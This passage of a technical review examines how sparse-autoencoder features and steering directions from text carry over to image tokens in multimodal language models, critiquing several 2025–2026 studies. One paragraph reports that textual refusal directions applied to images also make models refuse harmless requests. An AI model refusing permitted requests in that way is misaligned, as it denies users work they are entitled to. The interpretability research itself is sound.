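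Yang and colleagues traced how features contributed to particular answers. Features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier features mostly dealt with either images or text. In one exception, a picture of an unfinished sum activated features for numerals in the lower layers. Layer 20 is a rough estimate of where the change happens, because the team interpreted features by hand in a few examples.

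Some features seemed to group things by appearance. A picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and some features in the higher layers responded similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers. Another feature fired on pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look very different but all have "sea" in their names. Yang and colleagues see the appearance-based groups as a sign that the language model has a distinctly visual space.

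That conclusion goes a little too far. People also write about sea otters, seals and beavers as furry mammals that swim, so a feature learned from text could group them too. It would help to know whether these features fire on sentences about the same animals. A feature that fired mainly on charts, and seemed to follow the part of the axis around the number 3, is a better candidate for something that text-trained dictionaries lack, because people rarely describe that part of a chart in words.

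The team also tested whether such features affect the answer. They gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to match Earth. A text-trained transcoder that lacked these visual features would therefore miss a step on the way to the answer. However, the experiment used a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemma itself.

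A small experiment on LLaVA 1.5 also suggests that visual information survives the early layers. Olson and colleagues trained one dictionary on the projector's output and another on layer 6 of the language model. In their examples, most patches that activated the first dictionary also activated the second, as did some additional patches. These examples indicate where in the image the features fire, but not what they represent.

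The comparison of written definitions with descriptions of pictures, discussed in the previous section, has another weakness as evidence of shared features, because features that fire on almost any answer would fire on both. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a picture of a dog would show how much overlap to expect from such features alone.

### How many features are shared

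The best source for counts is Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained joint TopK dictionaries on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model from Alibaba. The dictionaries have 256 active features per token and explain over 99% of the variance.

A language model that accepts images described the parts of each picture where a feature fired. A larger language model then summarised those descriptions, separately summarised the text on which the feature fired, and scored whether the two summaries agreed. The table gives the results as rounded percentages of the features for which the models could name a meaning.

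| Layer | Images and text, same meaning | Images and text, different meanings | Images only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 55 | 18 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 52 | 19 | 5 |
| 15 | 22 | 46 | 27 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 27 | 7 |

At every layer, most features fire on both images and text, but only about 30% of those have the same meaning in both, even when any agreement score above zero counts as a match. In a modified version of the dictionary, one feature fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Anyone who labelled it from text alone would call it an umpire feature and misinterpret it when it fired on a pug. For an auditor, this may be a worse problem than a missing feature, because the wrong label would seem right and there would be no error to measure.

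The high rate of mismatches may be related to the 256 active features. A TopK dictionary always activates its full quota of features, so many of them may fit only loosely. Rajaram and colleagues allowed about five features per token, so fewer could activate by accident.

The automatic summaries may also hide some real matches. For one feature, the image summary was "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the text summary was "Big Ben". These could be the same concept at different levels of detail, or the feature could fire on clock towers in general and have a text label that is too narrow. The text used for labelling was also limited to one-sentence captions. Features for kinds of writing that never appear in captions had little to fire on, so the share of text-only features is probably too low.

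With depth, the share of features that fire on both images and text falls from 77% to 66%, and the share with the same meaning in both stays between 20% and 25%. Rajaram and colleagues instead found growth with depth. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the studies used different models, different numbers of active features and different judges. Growth with depth is therefore not yet established for multimodal models in general.

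Changing how a dictionary is trained can shift these shares substantially. Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring, related patches of each image into regions. During training, they penalised features that fired in several regions and regions that activated many features. At layer 15, the image-only share rose from 27% to 58%, and the share with the same meaning on images and text fell from 22% to 14%. The original and modified dictionaries both explained over 99% of the variance, so we can't use reconstruction to decide which set of shares is closer to the truth, and neither set is a direct count of the concepts in Qwen.

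Another approach is to fix the division in advance. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, built dictionaries with three sets of features: one that can fire only on image tokens, one that can fire only on text tokens, and one open to both. Training rewards each feature in the open set for responding similarly to an image and its accompanying text. Because the researchers choose the size of each set, the sizes are not evidence of how many shared concepts the model has. The contents are more informative:

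- Image-only features often fired on backgrounds that the accompanying text left out.
- Text-only features fired on cautious phrases such as "seems to".
- Shared features fired on things such as zebras, both in pictures and in words.

Liang and colleagues compared the shared features with those of an ordinary joint dictionary on three models, scoring how similar in meaning the images and text that activate a feature are. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.160 and the shared features scored 0.239. Gains were similar on a larger LLaVA model and on InternVL3-8B. Part of the gain may arise because only the shared features in the new dictionary were scored, which leaves out the features least likely to match. The new design still did best in a further comparison with equal feature budgets, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some shared concepts poorly separated from features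 that belong to images or text alone.

### What CLIP-style models add

More research exists on models such as CLIP, which produce one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption. Ordinary dictionaries for these vectors, called embeddings, contain mostly single-modality features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models. They gave every feature a modality score:

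score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0. In all four models, most features scored near 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

Many of these features nevertheless seemed to represent meaning that images and text share. Their directions were almost at right angles to those that distinguish images from text. Pairs of image and text features also often pointed in similar directions and fired on matching images and captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues call these links bridges and measure them by multiplying how strongly two features fire together by how similar their directions are. On this account, the model can connect a picture of a giraffe to the word "giraffe" through pairs of related features, without a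 single giraffe feature.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, reach a different conclusion by changing how the dictionary is trained. They propose that a shared concept should have equal energy in images and text, where energy is the average squared activation. For feature k, with activation zₖ, this means

E[zₖ² on images] = E[zₖ² on text]

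One method trains an "aligned" dictionary by adding a small reward to the training loss when a matching image and caption activate similar features. This pushes the dictionary towards equal energy, so the researchers checked whether it also invents shared concepts. They created artificial data with known concepts and measured how accurately each dictionary recovered when those concepts were active. When images and text used the same directions for shared concepts, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward had not made recovery less accurate.

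On real embeddings, the reward changed which features mattered. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the smallest of the six models, features that fire on both images and text contributed only a third as much as single-modality features to matching images with captions without the reward, and over four times as much with it. Explained variance fell only from 86% to 84%. In the other five models, removing all single-modality features barely affected the search for matching images and captions, so for those models it is close to true that shared features carry the entire match, as Dhimoïla and colleagues write. In CLIP ViT-B/32, removing them still noticeably reduced performance.

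Equal energy is a sensible test for a shared concept, but the result also depends on how often people mention what they see. Suppose blue sky is visible in 40% of photographs and appears in 4% of captions. A feature that fires on blue sky with the same strength in images and captions has ten times as much energy on images, and its modality score is 0.91. By either measure it looks like an image feature, even though it represents the same concept in both.

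These findings may not apply directly to a language model's residual stream. CLIP is trained to make the vectors for an image and its caption similar, which directly rewards representing their shared meaning. A LLaVA-style model is trained to predict the next word of an answer, and that objective doesn't require image tokens to resemble word tokens. A CLIP embedding also summarises a whole image or caption, whereas a residual stream has a separate vector at each position. The vectors at the hundreds of image positions need to hold local details for later layers, and those at text positions have to help predict the next word.

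Vector length is another obstacle. Papadimitriou and colleagues scaled all embeddings to the same length, but image vectors inside a language model can be far longer than text vectors. Even a perfectly shared feature could then have much more energy on images, so researchers would have to rescale these vectors before using the criterion. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested only models with separate image and text encoders and left open whether their results hold for models that generate text.

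### When a dictionary splits one concept in two

An image-only feature may represent something that text-trained dictionaries also capture. For example, the model may have a single direction for dogs, which the joint dictionary splits into one feature for dogs in pictures and another for dogs in writing. Liang and colleagues, following earlier work, call these "modality-split features". Training could produce them in at least two ways.

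Limiting the number of active features can make a feature look specific to text or images even when its direction suits both almost equally well. Suppose a dictionary keeps only the 20 strongest features for each input, and a feature needs an activation of at least 0.85 to be among them. A dog feature that reaches 0.90 on captions and 0.80 on photographs then appears only for captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues think this effect explains why so many features fire on a single modality even though their directions hardly distinguish images from text.

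The other is that combining two features can be cheaper. In the toy model from the earlier sections, suppose that every photograph has a 2 in third place, so that this number only marks the input as a picture. A photograph of a dog with no grass is then (1, 0, 2). A joint dictionary could describe it in two ways:

| Description | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (1, 0, 0) with weight 1, and "picture" (0, 0, 1) with weight 2 | 2 | 3 |
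| "Dog in a picture", a feature of length 1 pointing along (1, 0, 2), with weight √5 | 1 | 2.24 |

In the toy model, a dictionary can reconstruct a photograph of a dog exactly with either a single "dog in a picture" feature or separate "dog" and "picture" features. A penalty on the number of active features favours the single feature, and so does a penalty on total activation, which Rajaram and colleagues used. If the dictionary has enough features, it will learn "dog in a picture" for photographs and "dog" for text. Someone counting features would then find one image-only concept and one text-only concept, even though the toy model uses the same direction for dogs in both.

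A text-trained dictionary would do well on the content of this photograph. Its "dog" feature would correctly fire at 1, and it would miss only the constant marker. So the image-only shares from Qwen don't measure how much a text-trained dictionary misses. They may be too high because of splitting, or because joint training produces several copies of the same visual feature. Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features firing together.

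There is good evidence that splitting occurs. Using artificial data, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that an ordinary dictionary recovered the shared concepts poorly even though it reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image, and the numbers of image and text features shifted accordingly. The features with the most activation stayed much the same, so the mix mainly affected the rarely used ones.

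But splitting is unlikely to explain all image-only features. After Dhimoïla and colleagues encouraged features to be shared between images and text, some single-modality features remained, including one for badly cropped images, which has no obvious counterpart in captions. The chart feature in Gemma 3 seems similar. Neurons in the model itself also differ in whether they respond to images, text or both, and dictionary training cannot have caused that difference.

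The retrained dictionaries of Naghashyar and colleagues can't show whether image tokens contain new concepts. The large changes in their shallow-layer directions at image positions could mean that they do. But in the toy model, the direction also changes a lot between "dog" and "dog in a picture", with a cosine similarity of only 0.45, even though the concept stays the same.

A more direct test would be to train a text dictionary and a joint dictionary on the same layer of the same model. Before training the joint one, researchers would subtract the average image vector from the image activations and the average text vector from the text activations. In the toy model, this removes the constant 2 and the saving that favors the combined feature. They would then try to build the direction of each remaining image-only feature from a few text-trained features, using the search that Rajaram and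 colleagues used for ImageNet categories. They would do the same for random directions as a control, since enough features can approximate almost any direction. If a few text-trained features reproduced the image-only feature's direction, the text dictionary could already describe that concept, provided its features also fire on the image. If they did no better than on random directions, the text dictionary would lack that feature.

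## Whether the model uses text-derived directions when it reads an image

Adding a text-derived direction to a photograph's image tokens changes some multimodal models' output about the photograph but has no useful effect on other models. The clearest successes come from models that researchers had trained to fit a text dictionary, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary models.

### What steering adds to a label

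A feature's firing and its label are both correlational evidence. The marine-animal feature in the previous classification study fired on most photographs of dolphins, but the model could still produce the word "dolphin" from some other part of the same vectors. Steering tests this by changing the vectors. Researchers pick a direction v and a strength α, replace the activation x at some positions with

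x′ = x + α · v

and let the model finish its answer. A positive α adds the concept and a negative α subtracts it.

If adding a "cat" direction to image tokens makes the model describe a cat, then later layers can read that direction at image positions. But the model might not produce the direction itself when it processes a photograph of a cat. Subtracting the direction from the photograph's image tokens tests whether the model was relying on it.

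Both tests need a comparison with random directions of the same length, because any large enough change can disrupt an answer. The comparison matters most for removal, because damaging an image token can easily stop the model from mentioning a cat but is very unlikely to make the model mention a giraffe.

Steering can also produce labels. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a multimodal model an empty image, switched on one feature from a dictionary for its vision encoder, and asked the language model to describe the image. The same procedure could test the label of a text-trained feature at image positions. If the model described a dog when given an empty image with the "dogs" feature switched on, the label would fit the feature's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it.

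### Directions from pictures and from words in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues compared directions from images with directions from text in LLaVA-NeXT. To make an image direction, they averaged the activations over all image positions for pictures from each of two ImageNet categories, then subtracted the original category's average from the target category's. They made 50 such directions from random pairs of categories. They then added each direction at every image position of pictures from the original category and asked the model questions, such as where the thing shown would most likely be found. A judge model scored how far the answers had moved towards the target category and how coherent they still were. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters.

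Steering with the image directions had predictable effects. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. It described a live chicken as a roast chicken at medium strength and as a pizza at high strength. Steering was most effective in the early layers, which fits the earlier finding that the model barely needs its image tokens after layer 12.

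They then made directions from the category names in two ways. In one, they subtracted the vectors the model uses to score the two names as output words. In the other, they ran the names through the language model and took the activations at the layer they wanted to steer. Neither did better than random directions, and the image directions did far better than both.

This is good evidence that a text direction doesn't automatically work at image positions. But the text directions here were rather crude activations for bare names, not features of a text-trained dictionary. The activation for "crane" mixes the bird, the machine and other associations, whereas a dictionary feature is learned from a huge number of passages. The image directions were averages over many pictures, so part of their advantage may come from averaging rather than from being visual.

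The choice of layer may also have made the text directions less effective. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens in early layers are most similar to text vectors from the middle layers. Rajaram and colleagues took their text activations from the same layer they steered, so a direction from layer 16 might have worked at layer 4 even though the one from layer 4 did not. They attribute the failure to text-like features becoming more common in image tokens only in later layers, when the model no longer uses those tokens for its description.

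Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt their image directions from the features of their joint dictionary and found that combinations of only 20 features steered about as well as the originals. Researchers could better test a text-trained dictionary by rebuilding the same directions from its features and steering with the result. If 20 text-trained features also worked, the failure of the category names would matter much less.

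### Text-trained features in ordinary models

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered with features from text-trained dictionaries. They gave PaliGemma 2 a plain yellow-orange image and, at layer 20, added the Gemma Scope feature for red to the image tokens. As they raised the strength, "orange" became the most likely answer, peaking at a strength of 50, and beyond 75 "red" became the most likely. In other examples, steering from green to blue passed through teal, and steering from red to blue passed through purple.

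The intermediate colours suggest that the added direction combined with what the image tokens already contained. A model that only copied the word "blue" into its answer would be more likely to switch directly from "green" to "blue". This isn't conclusive, because a model that had picked up both words might also arrive at teal. The experiment shows that an ordinary multimodal model can read a text-trained feature at image positions, but Gan and colleagues never removed the feature from a red image, so they haven't shown that the model uses it to recognise red.

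They also tried to improve the model's answers. For spatial relations and for counting, they averaged the relevant dictionary features into one direction and tuned its layer and strength on separate questions. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when they steered only the image tokens:

| Model | Spatial relations, before and after | Counting, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 → 78.7 | 59.3 → 62.0 |
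| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 → 79.3 | 63.3 → 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 → 78.0 | 59.3 → 60.0 |

Each test had 150 questions, so the largest gain, 4.7 points, is seven questions. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, counting accuracy in Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 88.0%, far too large a gain to be luck. However, for CLEVR the team chose whichever of image tokens, text tokens or both worked best on a small sample, so the gain may come from the text positions. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions. A general "counting" direction contains no information about how many objects are in the picture. It might make the model attend more to number, or just help it answer in the required format.

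Evidence on removal comes from Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. They took a text vector t for an object, scaled it to length 1, and removed the part of each image vector that lay along it:

x′ = x − (x · t) t

This cut the number of objects the models wrongly reported by up to 25.7% on COCO photographs, without hurting performance. Jiang and colleagues also report high removal rates for objects that were in the picture. This seems to conflict with the LLaVA-NeXT result, especially since Rajaram and colleagues based their two text methods on Jiang's work. But Jiang's team only had to make the model stop mentioning an object, while Rajaram's had to make it describe a different one, which is harder.

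Refusal directions, which are directions in text activations that make a model decline a request, also transfer partially. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that they still work when the input includes images, but how well they work varies across models and layers, and they also make the model refuse harmless requests. The paper attributes the excess refusals largely to a misalignment between image and text activations, and corrects for it by re-centring the activations before steering.

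In the toy model, the constant 2 in every photograph separates image vectors from text vectors, but both use the same direction for dogs. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, the average vector for happy images was over ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar in images and text, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. When the team added directions at these layers while the model was generating images, directions from text had on average 84% of the effect of directions from images. The directions for left and right were the main exception and hardly transferred.

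Zeng and colleagues averaged each text direction over 100 pairs of short sentences that differed in one word. Their success makes it more likely that the bare category names were part of the problem in LLaVA-NeXT. The comparison is limited because generating an image is a different task from reading one, and UniAR learned to do both with the same weights.

### Training image tokens to fit a text dictionary

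Kravets and colleagues took a different approach with VISTA, changing the image tokens to suit the dictionary. The vision encoder, the language model and the text-trained dictionaries all stay frozen, and only the linear projector learns. Its loss has two terms:

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) · Σ ‖SAEₗ(eₗ) − eₗ‖²

L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words in a caption or answer. In the other term, eₗ is the vector of an image token at layer l, SAEₗ(eₗ) is the dictionary's approximation of it, and the sum runs over M, a chosen set of layers. Kravets and colleagues used the first five layers because this reduced accuracy the least while still making the tokens much easier to interpret.

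Training had the same two stages as in the running example, first on captions and then on instructions with answers. It took about 200 GPU hours with the smaller language model and 290 with the larger ones.

Both terms of the loss are necessary. A projector could satisfy the reconstruction term alone by turning every photograph into the same easily reconstructed vector, but the model then couldn't answer questions about the photograph. Neither term uses the features' labels, so nothing in the loss rewards the "dogs" feature for firing on dogs. Even so, the matching rate, the share of images for which at least one of the three strongest labels fits, roughly tripled with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B. It reached 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on a set of sketches, paintings, clip art and infographics unlike the training data. LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose tokens had fitted its dictionary badly at every layer,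 reached matching rates similar to Gemma's.

A high matching rate is easy to achieve, and the paper reports no comparison with labels from other images. But the paper applies the same test, with the same dictionaries, to ordinary projectors trained without the extra term, so labels that are easy to match can't explain the whole increase.

The effect on the model's abilities was mixed. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on GQA without and with the reconstruction term:

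| Vision encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 49.6 → 44.2 | 41.3 → 44.5 |
| DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 41.0 → 51.6 |
| I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 44.9 → 42.4 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint hurts small models because they have less room to represent things. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B also lost accuracy and is slightly larger than LLaMA-3.1-8B. The constraint may help most where the ordinary projector performed worst.

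### Turning a cat into a dog

To test whether the model uses the dictionary's features, Kravets and colleagues edited single objects in 100 COCO photographs. Each object covered 2% to 30% of the picture. They changed only the image tokens inside the box that people had drawn around the object. To remove a cat, they subtracted the direction of a "cat" feature, and to replace it, they added the direction of another object. With Gemma, they did this in the first three layers.

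A judge model then scored the new description from 0 to 2:

- 0 if the edit failed, for example because the description still mentioned the cat
- 1 if it worked but the description included new details that were not in the photograph
- 2 if it worked and added no false details

These are the average scores with Gemma-2-2B:

| Vision encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
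|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, the constraint made a very large difference. In one example, a cat on a couch with a pillow became a dog on a couch with a pillow. Dictionaries trained on the vision encoder itself scored at best 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement.

The replacement result is more convincing than the removal result. Of the 100 removals with DINOv2, 96 worked, but in 49 of those the model invented something. After the researchers removed the cat from the couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. Kravets and colleagues think that subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible. Random damage to the same tokens might have a similar effect, and they report no random directions for comparison. Damage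 is a poor explanation for the replacements, though, because in 87 of 100 cases the description named the new object and no longer mentioned the old one.

They also tested whether the edit changed what the model took from the picture or just made it more likely to say "dog". When they steered the text tokens accompanying the cat photograph instead, the model described a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it. This supports their interpretation, but they tried it on only one photograph.

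### Why the edits fail with CLIP

The constraint did not help with CLIP on Gemma-2-2B, probably because the information about an object isn't located where the object is. In the localisation test described earlier, VISTA models scored 92.7% with DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. If the tokens that represent the cat are mostly outside the cat's box, editing the tokens inside the box leaves them unchanged. Kravets and colleagues also tried steering every token with CLIP, but the model then described things that were not in the picture, such as a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

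Localisation accuracy explains only part of the difference in steering scores. With Gemma-2-9B, CLIP's localisation accuracy rose to 64.2%, but its steering scores reached only 0.36 for removal and 0.62 for replacement. I-JEPA's localisation accuracy was 70.2% or above with every language model, yet it still scored far below DINOv2 on steering. An encoder could place the strongest activation correctly but also spread weaker information about the cat over the rest of the picture, which a local edit would miss.

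The researchers may have edited the wrong tokens in CLIP, so its low scores are poor evidence about whether the model uses text-trained features. This matters because Venhoff and colleagues also used CLIP with Gemma-2-2B.

### A fit that training produced

Kravets and colleagues describe their steering results as "causal evidence that visual tokens inhabit the text SAE manifold", meaning the set of vectors that a text-trained dictionary describes well. This is a fair description of VISTA's image tokens, but VISTA's training penalised the projector for every departure from that set. The fit therefore shows that a projector can learn to produce such tokens, but not whether ordinary projectors do. Someone inspecting an existing model can't rely on VISTA's results unless the model's developers trained its projector in the same way.

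The scores for ordinary projectors, which are more relevant to existing models, are very low. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 removals and 97 of 100 replacements failed. With DINOv2 and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all 100 removals failed. At face value, these results suggest that ordinary multimodal models don't use text-trained features at image positions.

Some of the improvement from 0.22 to 1.43 may come from shorter image tokens rather than better alignment, since VISTA's penalty also rewards shorter tokens. All edits had a strength of 10, and ordinary image tokens can be extremely long vectors. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a token of length 1,000 by only about half a degree, but it turns a token of length 20 by about 27 degrees. The language model rescales each vector before processing it, so the edit would have little effect on the longer token.

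Researchers could check this by repeating the edits on ordinary projectors with a range of strengths, scaled to the length of each token's vector. Gan and colleagues had to make a similar adjustment, searching strengths from 10 to 60 for dictionary features in PaliGemma 2 but only from 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, where activations are much smaller. Without such a check, the failures are only weak evidence against the model naturally using text-trained features, and the colour experiment remains weak evidence in favour.

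### Whether the constraint discards detail

A projector can make image tokens fit a text dictionary by removing whatever the dictionary can't represent. In the toy model, setting the third number to zero would make the fit perfect. That would be harmless if the number only marked the input as a picture. But if it represented the angle of the dog's head, the model could no longer answer questions about the angle, and the reconstruction error would be low despite the loss.

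The reconstruction term penalizes details that the dictionary can't reconstruct but doesn't forbid them, so the projector can keep such a detail if it improves the answers enough. But the training answers mostly contain things that people put into words, which a text-trained dictionary is also likely to cover. Neither the reconstruction term nor the answer loss therefore does much to preserve visual details that people rarely describe.

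Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare visual concepts may activate broader, less precise features, and some of their results are consistent with a loss of detail. On the sketches and paintings, a constrained image token activated about 69 features on average and a text token about 79, assuming the dictionary has 16,384 features. The dictionary also reconstructed the image tokens slightly better than the text tokens. It is a little suspicious that image tokens needed fewer features than text tokens, given that dictionaries for a CLIP encoder needed around 500 features per image patch.

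The benchmark results give no clear answer. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the constraint reduced the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.5% to 62.4%, but with DINOv2 the share rose from 61.5% to 70.6%. LLaMA's large gains on GQA show that the constraint doesn't always remove information that ordinary questions need. But the questions in these benchmarks are mostly about objects and relations with common names, so the benchmarks would probably miss the loss of details that are hard to name, which is what matters here. A better test would be to train simple classifiers to read details such as the exact tilt of a cup from the image tokens, with and without the constraint.

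A closer fit to text could also make models report objects that aren't there. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) argues that image vectors in many multimodal models are already biased too far towards text, and that this causes hallucinations. VISTA deliberately moves image vectors closer to text, so if the argument applied directly, VISTA models should answer "yes" more often when asked about absent objects. On POPE, the share of "yes" answers that were correct fell in three of the nine combinations of encoder and language model, but rose in the other six, including all three with LLaMA. So VISTA does not seem to increase this kind of error consistently.

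### Steering two sets of features together

The edits described so far change one concept at a time. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) found that changing two sets of features together can worsen a model's reasoning, even when changing one set alone improves it. The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and a dictionary trained on that model's own activations, so they don't test whether text-trained features transfer.

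Zhou studied two sets of features using questions about coloured shapes on a small grid, such as how many triangles there were or what colour would complete a pattern. One set responded selectively to a type of task, and the other distinguished reasoning questions from plain captioning. Doubling the first set's activations at image positions raised accuracy on test questions by 0.4 percentage points, while changing both sets together lowered it by 1.7 points. On NLVR2, a benchmark with natural photographs, the first intervention raised accuracy by 2.5 points and the second lowered it by 6.3. Zhou kept the overall size of the change the same in both interventions, so a larger change does not explain the losses. The two sets' average directions partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.33, and Zhou argues that this is why they interfere.

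The result is hard to interpret. Zhou set the scale to 2 for the single set and 0.5 for the combined set to match the size of the change. Under the paper's formula, a scale of 0.5 halves the activations, so the experiment would compare strengthening one set with weakening both. Weakening useful features should lower accuracy even without interference. But the formula can't fully describe what Zhou did, because a scale of 1 should change nothing, yet it lowered accuracy by 16 points at an earlier layer.

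The control result is also fairly close to the main result. When Zhou shuffled which features belonged to the combined set, accuracy on the grid questions fell by 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 points for the real set. The model changed 14.7% of its answers in both cases. The larger losses on photographs are harder to dismiss, but Zhou reports the shuffled control only for the grid questions.

The effects of separate edits may not add up. VISTA can swap a cat for a dog by changing one feature's direction, but a typical image token in that model has dozens of active features. Correcting several at once, such as those for an animal, its colour and its position, would need its own test.

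## Image content after it reaches the text positions

Attention can carry image content from the image tokens to the word tokens that follow them. A text-trained dictionary fits word tokens well, so it could capture that content there even if it describes image tokens badly. Multimodal models do move a lot of image content to the text positions, often in their middle layers. The evidence that text-trained features can represent it there is encouraging but indirect, since the closest experiments used dictionaries that were also trained on multimodal activations.

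### When the model stops needing its image tokens

The earlier finding that LLaVA-NeXT barely depends on its image tokens after layer 12 of 32 comes from an experiment by Rajaram and colleagues. They set the residual stream to zero at every image position, one layer at a time, and had the model write its description from what remained. Doing this in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but the damage shrank sharply towards the middle of the network.

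A judge model rated the coherence of each description, not its accuracy, so a fluent description of a cat on a chair would have scored well even if the photograph showed a dog on a sofa. The result after layer 12 therefore can't rule out that the model lost details. The early collapse is also ambiguous. A model that had only lost access to the photograph should still write fluent sentences, so the zeros probably disrupted the model's language as well as removing the picture.

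Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured accuracy instead. They removed every image token at a given layer and looked for the depth from which this no longer lowered accuracy. They call this depth the information horizon. It was around layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B for general questions and around layer 24 for reading text in pictures.

They also measured how much each image token k helped by itself:

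I(k) = p(answer | text and token k) − p(answer | text only)

Each image token's score is based on the probability of the correct answer's first token. In layers 1 to 7, tokens on important parts of a picture, such as a baseball player, scored much higher than tokens on the grass. By layer 16, they all scored close to zero. The score could miss content that the model reads from several tokens together, but removing all the image tokens at layer 16 also barely changed accuracy on general questions.

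*Find the Fungible* (2026) applied a stricter standard to the same model, allowing a loss of only 1%. Across 14 performance measures, the horizon ranged from layer 10 for questions about science diagrams to layer 31 for questions about charts, with a median of 18. The horizon for diagrams may be early partly because the model can answer some of the questions from general knowledge, so removing the picture doesn't affect those answers.

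| Model | Task | Layer from which the model can do without image tokens | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Writing a coherent description | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reading text | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reading charts | 31 of 32 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General questions | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reading text | 27 of 28 | 96% |

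### Whether image tokens become readable too late

In the frozen Gemma model of the running example, Venhoff and colleagues found that image tokens began to fit the text-trained dictionaries only around layer 18 of 26, or 69% of the way through. LLaVA-NeXT no longer needed its image tokens after 38% of its layers. If both figures held for one model, a text-trained dictionary would start to describe the image tokens well only after the model had extracted the information it needed from them.

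That is plausible for simple descriptions in the older LLaVA models, but it isn't a general rule. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still uses its image tokens at 69% of its depth, even for general questions, and both models in the accuracy tests need them through later layers when the task involves reading text. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of test. Measuring the frozen Gemma model's accuracy while removing its image tokens layer by layer would show whether it still uses them at the depth where the dictionary begins to fit.

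Image tokens also keep their content after the model has stopped using them. Rajaram and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the thousand ImageNet categories from the average image token, and the classifiers did well throughout LLaVA-NeXT. A dictionary could therefore correctly detect a dog at the image positions of layer 24 even though the model's description no longer depended on those positions.

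### What the question's words carry

The image content that the model has taken must be at the text positions, and some of it is in surprising places. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B, a large multimodal model, to describe 80 photographs. They blocked attention between groups of tokens and used the F1 score to compare the objects in the new description with those in the original. Even harmless interventions scored only about 0.8, because the judge model didn't always list the same objects.

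Blocking attention from the answer's tokens to the image tokens gave a score of 0.4. The model still named the main objects and some simple spatial relations, although the answer could draw only on the tokens of the request, "describe the image". The request is the same for every photograph, so its tokens must already have contained information about the objects from the image.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead stopped the request's words from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the answer could still attend to the image directly. They conclude that the model depends on the summary stored in the request. That may be right, but this blocking could also make the model behave as if there were no image. The score of 0.4 is stronger evidence, because in that case the image content got through despite the blocking.

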